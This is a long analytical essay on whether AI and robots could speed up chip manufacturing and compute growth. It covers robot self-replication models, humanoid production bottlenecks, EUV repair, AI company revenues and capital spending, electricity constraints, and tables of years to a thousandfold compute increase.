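A strong sign that AI was speeding up the chip production loop would be fabs going from groundbreaking to full output in less time, especially in Taiwan, where builders have already removed many of the avoidable delays. Another would be a new process reaching a high yield in months instead of one or two years. The Samsung engineer said that a rise in ASML's output from 65 machines to over 200 within two years would be a reason to reconsider. ASML plans to reach only 110. For ASML to reach 200, Zeiss would need far more room to make mirrors, and unless Zeiss learned to build much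 faster, construction would be under way in Oberkochen up to four years before the extra machines reached a fab.

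## What robots would change

Zeiss needs more buildings, machines and trained people to make more mirrors. Robots able to do any physical job could construct the buildings and machines, do the work of the trained people, and build more robots. Several researchers argue that industry would then grow the way a population does. If they are right, chip production could eventually grow much faster than ASML's plans suggest.

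### Workers that factories can make

Benjamin Todd sets out the basic argument in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories produce about twice as much, which economists call constant returns to scale. Today an economy can reinvest its output in machines but not in workers, so extra machines soon have nobody to run them. Robots would remove that limit. If a million robots and their factories could build another million robots and their factories, the two million could build two million more in the same time.

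Todd cites a growth model by Erdil and Besiroglu in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 make output grow by 30 percent a year, doubling it every 2.6 years. Growth would be faster still if AI also improved the technology. Erdil can accept this model and still expect long timescales, because the model assumes that the robots already exist. Todd describes a camp that expects a slower takeoff and doubts the software feedback loop, but still expects these physical feedback loops to accelerate over 5 to 20 years.

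Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, divides the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then autonomous machines copy themselves, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. Davidson and MacAskill argue that output could eventually double every week, but nobody has built the technology that the last stage requires. Todd also draws on Forethought's 2025 paper "The Industrial Explosion", which predicts that energy will run short before raw materials. It estimates that 5 percent of the solar energy reaching Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. That is a limit on how large industry could become, and it gives little idea of how long the first doublings would take.

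### How quickly a robot pays for itself

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher whose work led to Davidson's forecast for Open Philanthropy, has made the best-known estimates of those first doublings. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he began by arguing that billions of people could do skilled physical work before there were many robots, because an AI could watch through a headset and tell an untrained worker exactly what to do.

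Car factories would meanwhile switch to making robots. Shulman compared the two products by weight. If a car weighs 1.5 tons and a robot 90 kilograms, the material used to make 60 million cars a year would be enough for a billion robots a year.

He then estimated how soon a robot could produce enough value to cover the cost of its own replacement. A $50,000 robot that works day and night and produces $200,000 of value a year does so in three months. But the factory has to double too. If a $1 billion factory makes 100,000 robots a year, spreading its cost over ten years of production adds $1,000 to the cost of each robot. If the whole system has to double in one year, the factory's cost has to be spread over only that year's robots, which adds $10,000 to each.

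Shulman expected mass production, better designs and the end of labour costs to offset this tenfold rise. He concluded that the number of robots would at first double in less than a year, and later in a few months. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he said that someone who thought robots and solar panels were already close to their limits could argue for a doubling time of one to four years.

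William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse reach a similar payback time in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They assume that a robot costs $100,000 and earns $200,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six months. They add that outside investors could make the number of robots grow faster than the robots' earnings alone would allow.

These payback times depend on today's wages. The first robots would earn what a skilled worker earns, but a billion robots would push down the price of their work, so each would take longer to pay for itself. The doubling time of the whole system depends instead on how much machinery, material and energy it takes to make more of everything. Shulman made the same distinction, but his figures for the physical side are rough judgements.

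### What industries buy from one another

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses the American government's input-output tables instead of wages. These tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminum. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder assumes that robots and chips replace the human workers, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together.

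To illustrate the calculation, suppose factories and machines worth $100 million can make another $100 million worth a year, after replacing whatever wears out. If nobody consumes any of the output, industry doubles in a year. If people consume half, industry grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 20 months. Binder gives the same doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output.

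Binder finds that a fully automated economy using the methods of 2017 could double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has few autonomous robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two more to double again.

This is better evidence than payback times, since it counts the mines, power plants and factories that robots would need, but it is less convincing for chips. In Binder's model, making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly slows growth, because they are a small part of total output. But an economy that doubled every year would still need roughly twice as many chips every year, and paying more would not shorten the time it takes to shape the mirrors in EUV machines. ASML's planned growth of 30 percent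 a year would double its output of these machines only every 2.6 years. Robots could use chips from older processes that don't need EUV, but the most capable AI would still compete for the newest chips.

### A thousandfold expansion

If the world had a million robots able to do all the work of making more robots, including the mining and construction, ten doublings would bring the number to 1.024 billion. If the doubling time stayed the same, this would take ten times as long as one doubling.

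| Doubling time | Robots after 5 years | Robots after 10 years | Years to reach about 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 million | 1.02 billion | 10 |
| 2 years | 5.7 million | 32 million | 20 |
| 2.6 years | 3.8 million | 14 million | 26 |
| 5 years | 2 million | 4 million | 50 |

A robot that never rests works about as many hours as four people with 40-hour weeks. The first million robots would do the work of about four million people, too few to show up clearly in world output. Five years later, robots would do the work of more than 130 million people if their number doubled every year, but only eight million if it doubled every five years.

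The 50-year case fits the view that takeoff lasts decades, but it assumes robots never get better at building robots. If the first doubling took five years and each later one took 20 percent less time than the one before, all ten doublings would take about 22 years, and the last would take eight months.

### Getting to the first million

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) looks at the stage before robots build robots. It estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A new humanoid factory would take 6 to 9 months to build in China if money were not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries.

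The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. A typical simple humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry used any. Shulman's billion robots a year would need 2,000 times that supply. So the weight of the cars a factory makes is a poor guide to how many robots it could produce soon after conversion.

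Reducers are much easier to make than EUV mirrors, though. Manufacturers make them to within micrometers instead of nanometers and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière consider a case in which robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume human managers and engineers, so their estimate doesn't test Shulman's claim that very capable AI could do much better.

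Robots would not speed up their own production much at this stage. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would employ only 40,000 to 120,000 people. Most of the labour that robots could replace is at the suppliers that make the parts, machine tools and metal. Human hours per robot, added up over the whole supply chain, would therefore be a better measure than robot sales of whether industry has begun to expand itself.

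### What robots can do now

Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter (Modern Robotics & A.I., *China's humanoid robot makers explained*, 2026). Other counts for the first half range from 19,100 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026) to the more than 40,000 that a Chinese industry body claims for China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

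Few of these robots do factory work. Counterpoint estimates that 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data.

The robots' control software improved a lot in 2026. In November, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 (Parada, 2026), which turns camera images and instructions into movements. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) describes a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid made by the American company Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into sorted containers. It succeeded 96 percent of the time. Google DeepMind did not publish the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line.

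Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of extra training had improved the model considerably, and that it performed only slightly worse on the real factory line. If that holds for other jobs, robots could learn new factory tasks quickly. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports less even results on other movements, with success rates of 93 percent for closing a toolbox, 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model never closed the toolbox or swept up the rubbish.

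General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. According to Binder, they already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. For finer movements, developers train models on recordings of people operating machines by remote control. Robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

Some researchers think physical work will stay hard for machines long after office work becomes easy, an idea known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) includes an example in which machines take over physical work about 80 years after cognitive work. The example assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computation per hour of human labour as cognitive work, and that computing power grows by 22 percent a year. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, as AI's has recently,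 the lag would be about 13.5 years.

### Repair and construction in chip factories

Even excellent humanoid robots would have little to do in a working fab, because automatic systems already carry the wafers between machines. People mainly maintain and repair the equipment. The Samsung engineer who estimated what AI would add to chip output thought that perfectly reliable humanoids would spoil fewer wafers, but that this would raise a fab's production by less than 1 percent. A robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so fab operators would want months of tests before letting a robot near an EUV machine.

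That argument is strong for fabs that are already running, but construction needs far more labour. If a large fab takes 40 million hours to build, and a robot works as fast as a person for 8,000 hours a year, 5,000 robots could supply all the labour in a year. About 100,000 could do the same for all 20 fabs and production lines that SEMI expects to start construction in 2026. Producing enough robots would not take long, since Counterpoint expects shipments of over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, but today's robots can't do the work.

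Robots would help more by letting companies build many fabs at once, especially in places with few experienced builders, than by speeding up each project. More labour would not shorten every project in proportion. Taiwanese builders already finish a fab in about 13 months, and robots would not make concrete harden faster.

Shulman's main reply is that AI could guide people through each task. He thinks this could remove one of the biggest obstacles to faster growth at companies such as ASML and TSMC, which is training new staff. The Samsung engineer also expects AI to make training much faster, and notes that entry-level technician courses already take only 8 to 10 weeks. If they are right, AI could relieve much of the labour shortage in chipmaking before capable robots arrive, so the robots would add less.

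Production might not be limited much if people had to keep doing some of the repairs. Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needs people, production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks can move to that one. In chipmaking, moving workers would take time, since technicians need two years to qualify fully.

Shulman accepted that a step with a fixed duration could hold back growth, but said he had not found a good example. Chipmaking has several, including mirrors that take months to shape and wafers that spend months in a fab. These waits make fast doubling harder, though they don't cap output permanently. If a generation of fabs and machines takes two years to build, capacity can double every year only if each generation quadruples the total.

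### Materials, land and permits

Robots also can't double the supply of ore, land or building permits at will. On minerals, Binder replies that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would have to build many more solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, and Binder estimates that it would double in closer to two years than one.

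Binder and Shulman both rely on competition between governments to provide land and permits. Shulman notes that some places, such as China and Dubai, already allow very fast construction. Binder expects that if one American state banned robot factories, a neighbour would welcome them and collect the profits. This is plausible for factories that make robots or solar panels, but less so for EUV machines. A few firms in the Netherlands and Germany hold most of the skills needed to make them, and a neighbouring country can't easily replace those firms, so a delayed permit in Oberkochen, Germany, could hold back advanced chip production everywhere.

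### From metal brackets to an EUV machine

The Mercedes robot handled light parts in open bins, where a dropped bracket costs almost nothing. Someone repairing an EUV machine has to find the fault, open a vacuum system without letting in particles, and replace the right part. They then have to reconnect everything and prove that the machine prints correctly again. The machine costs about $300 million, and one that can expose 230 wafers an hour loses about 5,500 exposures each day it is idle.

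Long repairs also require much higher reliability at each step. If a repair has 50 steps and a robot gets each one right 96 percent of the time, it completes the whole repair without a mistake only 13 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, it could fail at no more than about one step in 5,000. A robot that noticed and corrected its mistakes could make more of the harmless ones, such as dropping a bolt, but not of those it can't undo, such as scratching a mirror.

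A convincing demonstration would have robots replace a major part of a working EUV machine, from diagnosis to the first good wafer, without anyone touching the machine. They would have to do this many times. Three hundred repairs in a row without a serious error would show, with 95 percent confidence, that such errors happen in fewer than one in a hundred repairs. The robots would also have to finish at least as quickly as human technicians and leave the machines running just as well.

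Robots that repair EUV machines would still not increase the number that ASML can build. To do that, robots would have to assemble a new machine, or make its optics at Zeiss, with far fewer hours of human work and no loss of quality. This would be much stronger evidence that the chip industry could expand itself than even large numbers of humanoid robots sorting car parts.

ASML could test Shulman's first stage much sooner and more cheaply by giving new technicians a headset and an AI instructor, then comparing their repairs with those of experienced colleagues. If the newcomers did nearly as well after a few weeks, chipmakers could start to expand their skilled workforce without waiting for robots.

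## Whether earnings and electricity can support the expansion

New fabs and robots are expensive, and the chips they produce need electricity. AI companies are expanding faster than their revenue alone could fund, and some new data centers wait years for a grid connection. A shortage of money or power would slow every feedback loop that needs more chips.

### When AI pays for its own growth

Cunningham and colleagues combine the economic loop, in which AI's earnings pay for more chips, with the software loop in one condition. Suppose AI becomes 1 percent more capable. That gain leads to further gains by three routes:

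1. The better AI finds better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable.
2. The better AI earns more, and the money buys computing power and data for training the next AI.
3. The better AI earns more, and the money buys computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms.

If the further gains add up to more than 1 percent, progress keeps speeding up even if developers hire no more people. On the rough figures given earlier for the software loop, the first route returns a little under 0.6 percent, so the two economic routes would together have to return a little over 0.4 percent. Nobody has measured the economic returns, and measuring them would require estimating five more quantities, such as how much more customers pay when AI improves.

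The second route is the easiest to check. Acting alone, and only through computing power, it would accelerate progress only if doubling computing power more than doubled revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. The stock of AI chips has grown slightly faster, about 3.3-fold a year, and some of the revenue growth also came from better algorithms. The second route therefore doesn't yet seem strong enough to accelerate progress by itself, though it could still contribute.

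The condition also assumes that more money buys proportionally more chips, which is truer for one developer than for the whole industry.

### One company and a whole economy

The loop can work for one company long before it affects national statistics. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and spends half of it on computing power, which it uses to build a model good enough to double its revenue. If it spends the same share and gets the same result every year, after five years it earns $320 billion a year and its computing budget is 32 times as large.

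If the country's output is $30 trillion a year, roughly that of the United States, the developer's extra revenue equals 0.03 percent of it in the first year and about 0.5 percent in the fifth. Economists would probably not notice the first few doublings. The revenue may also add less to national output than these percentages suggest, since customers may pay for AI by spending less on something else.

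AI's effect on whole economies is still hard to see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three years.

### What AI earned in 2026

Anthropic is the clearest example of the loop in a single company. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45 percent more than in the previous quarter (Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*) and about 12 times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026)), so its revenue covered about 97 percent of its operating costs. At the end of October,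 its annualized revenue was about $81 billion, $10 billion more than a month earlier (钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026)).

OpenAI relies much more on investors. Its quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion, judging by a comparison with Anthropic in 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), so customers covered only about two fifths of its costs. At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent less than it had planned.

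OpenAI released its disappointing new model, GPT-6.2, only on November 17, so it can't explain most of the two-month slowdown, though reports largely blame it. Its reception still shows that a more capable model doesn't always earn more. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model very smart and admitted that OpenAI still had a lot of work to do to make it easier to use. OpenAI's previous major model, GPT-6, sold well, and the company's revenue rose by nearly 50 percent in the quarter when it released that model.

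Some of Anthropic's growth may also have come at OpenAI's expense. A customer who switches gives one developer more money for chips and the other less, so the loop can look stronger at the company gaining customers than it is across the industry.

### Who pays for the data centers

Technology companies are buying far more equipment than AI revenue could pay for. Capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency expects that spending to rise by 75 percent in 2026, which would bring it to more than $700 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning at a rate of about $131 billion a year by late 2026. Even if they spent all of it on computing power, it would cover less than a fifth of the 2026 capital spending.

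This comparison leaves out what the technology companies earn from their own AI products, and it doesn't spread the cost of equipment over the years it lasts. If $700 billion of equipment and buildings lasted five years on average, it would cost $140 billion a year. But each further year of spending at that level would add another $140 billion to the annual cost, so AI revenue would have to keep rising to catch up.

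The rest of the money comes from older businesses, lenders and shareholders. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion. Its free cash flow, the operating cash left after such spending, was negative $9.1 billion. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt that quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Meta's free cash flow also turned negative, although it still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

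Only spending paid for by AI earnings is fully part of the feedback loop, because it rises when AI becomes more useful. Google's search advertising would pay for chips even if its models stopped improving. But advertising and AI earnings are not fully separate, since Alphabet says that AI has made people search more.

Cloud revenue is hard to classify too. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026) reports that AI developers were among the customers behind the growth. When a developer pays Google with investors' money, Google records revenue although no user has paid for AI. When the developer pays with revenue from its customers, adding the two companies' revenues counts the same money twice.

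Investment can still keep the loop going for a time. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors finance most of the developers' budgets because of what they expect the companies to become, and that a better model can raise a budget by attracting investment as well as customers. In effect, investors pay now for chips that they expect future customers to pay for. If those customers don't come, the developer will still have the extra chips but will find it harder to raise money for the next round.

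Investors became more cautious in the autumn. Alphabet's shares fell nearly 13 percent the day after it reported these results, cutting its market value by more than $500 billion (EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026)). Meta's had fallen 7 percent after its own report a week earlier. OpenAI cut the target for its latest fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised about $11 billion by early November. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

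Losing outside money would affect future growth more than current spending. Alphabet's operations paid for 82 percent of what it spent in the third quarter. But *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. At the third quarter's rate, its operations would bring in about $169 billion a year, a little over half of the 2027 figure.

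Anthropic has also promised to spend money it hasn't yet earned. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030. The payments due by then average about $108 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's current annual rate of revenue. Anthropic could meet them with two thirds of its revenue if that revenue doubled and then stayed level, but it would need a great deal of outside money if revenue stopped growing now.

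### How much computing the electricity allows

The IEA's November 2026 World Energy Outlook projects that data centers will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 (Kitson 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The IEA's earlier report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gave a similar total and projected that electricity use by data centers built mainly for AI would triple between 2025 and 2030, growing about 25 percent a year.

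How much computing the electricity can support depends on how quickly chips become more efficient. The table compares the IEA's projection of electricity use by AI data centers with a faster case in which it keeps growing by 50 percent a year, as it did in 2025.

| Computing per unit of electricity doubles every | Growth in AI computing if electricity triples in five years | Growth if electricity rises 50% a year |
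|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.6-fold a year (10-fold in total) | 1.9-fold a year (24-fold in total) |
| 2 years | 1.8-fold a year (17-fold in total) | 2.1-fold a year (43-fold in total) |
| 1 year | 2.5-fold a year (96-fold in total) | 3-fold a year (243-fold in total) |

At the recent pace of 3.3-fold a year, AI computing power would grow about 390-fold in five years. None of the cases in the table allows that much. If efficiency doubled every two years, that growth would take about 69 times as much electricity. If AI data centers used even 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, they would need 6,900 in 2030, about a fifth of the world's projected electricity use.

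Efficiency may be improving faster than the table assumes. In 2025, AI data centers used 50 percent more electricity while the stock of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. Taken at face value, that means 2.2 times as much computing per unit of electricity. But part of that gain probably came from using numbers with fewer bits, and the number of bits can't keep falling for long. Some of the chips counted may also have been sold but not yet switched on.

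The middle row's 1.8-fold growth is close to the 1.6-fold growth that chip factories could support once AI has taken all the advanced wafers it can get. Electricity is therefore more likely to hold back AI in the next few years, while AI's share of advanced wafers is still rising, than later.

Better software can make this computing much more useful. The IEA estimates that improvements in software and chips have together cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. Demand has still grown because people use AI more and for harder work. Generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as producing a simple text answer.

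### Waiting for a connection

The world can produce the electricity. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* cites an IEA forecast that world consumption will rise by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year until 2030. The entire five-year increase for data centers is less than half of one year of that growth.

The difficulty is delivering a lot of power to a few places quickly. The IEA counts 93 large AI data centers with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, according to *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026). Running at full power all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, or about 85 percent of the projected increase in electricity use for all data centers. *Key questions on energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with timelines of up to six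 years. It also lists memory and advanced packaging, so a data center with plenty of power may still have to wait for chips.

Higher electricity prices alone would hardly deter developers. An Nvidia GB300 processor rated at 1,400 watts would use about $1,200 of electricity a year at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. If the processor and its share of the data center cost $50,000 and lasted five years, they would cost $10,000 a year, and doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by only about 11 percent.

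Some American developers are building gas power stations next to their data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection. The IEA calculates that, to supply power reliably, these stations need 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data center uses. It expects them to provide 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030. But turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, so developers may have to wait for turbines instead.

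Some of the delay in connecting to the grid comes from rules and could end without new power lines. Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting to connect worldwide, including solar farms, wind farms, batteries and data centers. IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better grid technology and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of them in the near term. A data center that agreed to use less power for a few hours when the grid was strained could connect sooner.

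Local opposition could cancel this gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it ended at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion ended over three years, a small amount compared with the more than $700 billion that five companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

### Revenue and investment to 2031

Starting from $131 billion a year, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI would be very different five years later if its growth rate were even slightly different.

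| Path | Annual revenue after five years |
|---|---|
| Rises by $10 billion every month, as Anthropic's did in October | $0.7 trillion |
| Triples at first, but the growth rate falls by 30 percent with each doubling | about $2.5 trillion |
| Triples every year | $32 trillion |

People who expect takeoff to last decades would find the first two paths most plausible. The second uses the slowdown Erdil assumed for Nvidia's sales. If the developers on that path spent two thirds of their revenue on computing power, the money would cover about $1.7 trillion of spending a year, more than twice what the five technology companies plan for 2026. On the first path, the same share would cover less than $500 billion, so investment would have to fall unless other businesses and investors kept paying for it. A crash in AI spending would therefore fit the view that takeoff takes decades.

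After about four and a half years, the third path would pass $20 trillion, which is Erdil's estimate of what all the world's remote workers earn. To support that, AI would have to replace most office work at roughly human wages, or earn a lot from physical work as well.

Investment can't keep growing at its present rate for much longer either. If spending rose by 75 percent a year from $700 billion, it would reach $11.5 trillion in 2031, about a tenth of the world's current output. EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026) reports that Bank of America forecasts slower growth, with data center spending rising about 45 percent a year, from $1 trillion in 2026 to $2.1 trillion in 2028.

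If growth starts slowly before becoming explosive, revenue could follow the second path for most of the five years. AI customers would pay for a rising share of investment, and revenue growth would speed up again as the fabs and power stations now under construction opened. The IEA also thinks electricity use could exceed its projections after 2030, once investment has eased some shortages. Doubling computing power would then have to more than double revenue, unless software made up the difference.

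The software view makes the weakest predictions about money. Developers could become far more capable without buying many more chips, and they might use their chips for research instead of selling access to them. Revenue could then stay flat while progress sped up. Falling share prices would also matter less, because the chips already in data centers would keep running whoever owned them. But a developer that depends on investors, such as OpenAI, might have to cut its research. If developers sold their better models widely, revenue per chip should rise steeply.

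## What timescales the different assumptions imply

A small difference in yearly growth can move a forecast date by a decade. A useful way to compare the assumptions is to estimate how many years AI's computing power would take to grow a thousandfold under each. The same target works for chips and software combined, because in recent years a thousandfold gain in effective compute has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

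### A thousandfold increase in compute

If compute grows by a factor g each year, a thousandfold increase takes

years = ln 1,000 / ln g = 6.91 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* puts the growth of total AI computing capacity since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. Since ln 3.3 is 1.19, a thousandfold increase at that pace takes 6.91 / 1.19 = 5.8 years.

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will soon grow at the same rate, and a thousandfold increase will take 7.5 years.

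Both rates depend on AI taking a larger share of the world's advanced wafers every year. Once that share stops rising, growth comes only from producing 14 percent more wafers a year and doubling the computing power per wafer every two years (41 percent a year), so g = 1.14 × 1.41 = 1.61. The thousandfold increase then takes 6.91 / 0.478 = 14.5 years.

The 41 percent is an assumption, because the available measurements are per dollar or per chip. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the performance a dollar buys grew about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. It also finds that Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at 5.5 times the price, which works out to annual growth of about 80 percent per chip but only 49 percent per dollar.

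Neither figure can directly replace the 41 percent. A GB300 contains more silicon than a P100, so the gain per wafer was smaller than the gain per chip. The figure per dollar shifts whenever Nvidia changes its profit margin, even if computing power per wafer stays the same. If the gain per wafer were nevertheless between 36 and 66 percent a year, the thousandfold increase would take 10.8 to 15.8 years.

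If investors held their spending constant and performance per dollar kept growing by 49 percent a year, a thousandfold increase in performance would take about 17 years.

The table shows how the result changes with faster wafer growth or better chips. The last column assumes that AI's share of advanced wafers also rises from 10 to 100 percent. That increase provides a factor of ten, so wafer growth and better chips together have to provide only a factor of 100.

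| Assumption | Growth with a constant share | Years if AI's share stays constant | Years if AI's share rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers grow 14% a year, computing per wafer doubles every two years | 1.61-fold a year | 14.5 | 9.6 |
| Wafers grow 18.2%, the Samsung engineer's highest figure with AI | 1.67-fold | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Wafers grow 30% | 1.84-fold | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| Wafers grow 14%, computing per wafer doubles every year | 2.28-fold | 8.4 | 5.6 |
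| Wafers double every year, computing per wafer doubles every two years | 2.83-fold | 6.6 | 4.4 |

If AI now uses about a tenth of advanced wafers, the last column is the better guide to the time remaining from today. If it already uses 40 percent, the first row gives 12.5 years instead of 9.6. Electricity could also slow the faster paths. If the supply to AI data centers triples in five years, as the IEA projects, and chip efficiency doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase in AI computing power takes about 12 years, no matter how many wafers AI gets.

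Interviews cited by Forethought give the fourth row some support. Interviewees thought that an AI that could design chips and think 100 times as fast as human designers might make hardware progress two to four times as fast over the next year. Keeping that up for eight years is much harder, because computing power per wafer has to double more than eight times on the 8.4-year path, while the physical limits described earlier leave today's kind of transistor about eight doublings of energy efficiency. Chips could use more power to make up the difference, but a second thousandfold increase would probably need a different technology.

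### Adding software

Gains in algorithmic efficiency multiply gains in compute. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year while compute grows 1.61-fold a year, effective compute grows 1.61 × 3 = 4.8-fold a year, and a thousandfold gain takes 4.4 years instead of the 14.5 years it would take with compute growth alone.

*The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. Cheaper chips and competition between sellers account for part of this, so the fall in price overstates software progress. Dividing by 1.49, to remove the 49 percent yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, leaves a factor of 3.4 to 6.7, which still includes the effect of competition. Multiplying the original factor of 5 to 10 by growth in compute would count the improvement in chips twice.

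A larger uncertainty is whether algorithms would keep improving as fast if the supply of chips grew more slowly. If all recent algorithmic progress depended on the growing supply of chips, each doubling of compute produced about 0.92 doublings of algorithmic efficiency (ln 3 / ln 3.3). If compute grew only 1.61-fold a year, efficiency would then grow about 1.55-fold a year.

| Software progress | Years to a thousandfold gain in effective compute if compute grows 1.61-fold a year | Years if compute grows 3.3-fold a year |
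|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 5.8 |
| Slows in line with chips | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Threefold a year | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Tenfold a year | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Ten times today's pace | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the last row, software efficiency triples about every five weeks, so the supply of new chips hardly matters. In the second row, however, doubling the pace of chip improvement would cut the time from 7.5 years to 4.4.

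A takeoff that lasts decades therefore requires software progress to slow down as well. Suppose wafer output grows 14 percent a year, computing power per wafer doubles only every four years, and software progress slows in line with chip progress. A thousandfold gain in effective compute then takes about 12 years, and a millionfold gain takes about 24. If software efficiency kept tripling every year with the same chip progress, the millionfold gain would take less than ten years.

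### How much each step moves the date

The next table varies one step at a time and holds the others at 14 percent wafer growth, a doubling of computing power per wafer every two years, a constant share of wafers and a yearly tripling of software efficiency. The last two columns give the difference in years between the slow value and the fast one.

| Step | Slow and fast values | Effect on a thousandfold gain in compute | Effect on a thousandfold gain in effective compute |
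|---|---|---|---|
| Chip improvement | Computing per wafer doubles every four years, or every year | 14.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Robots | Wafers grow 14% a year, or double every year | 7.8 years | 1.2 years |
| AI's share of wafers | Constant, or rises tenfold | 4.8 years | 1.5 years |
| AI doing office work for fabs | Wafers grow 14% a year, or 18.2% | 1.0 year | 0.1 years |
| Software | Slows in line with chips, or runs at ten times today's pace | None | 6.9 years |

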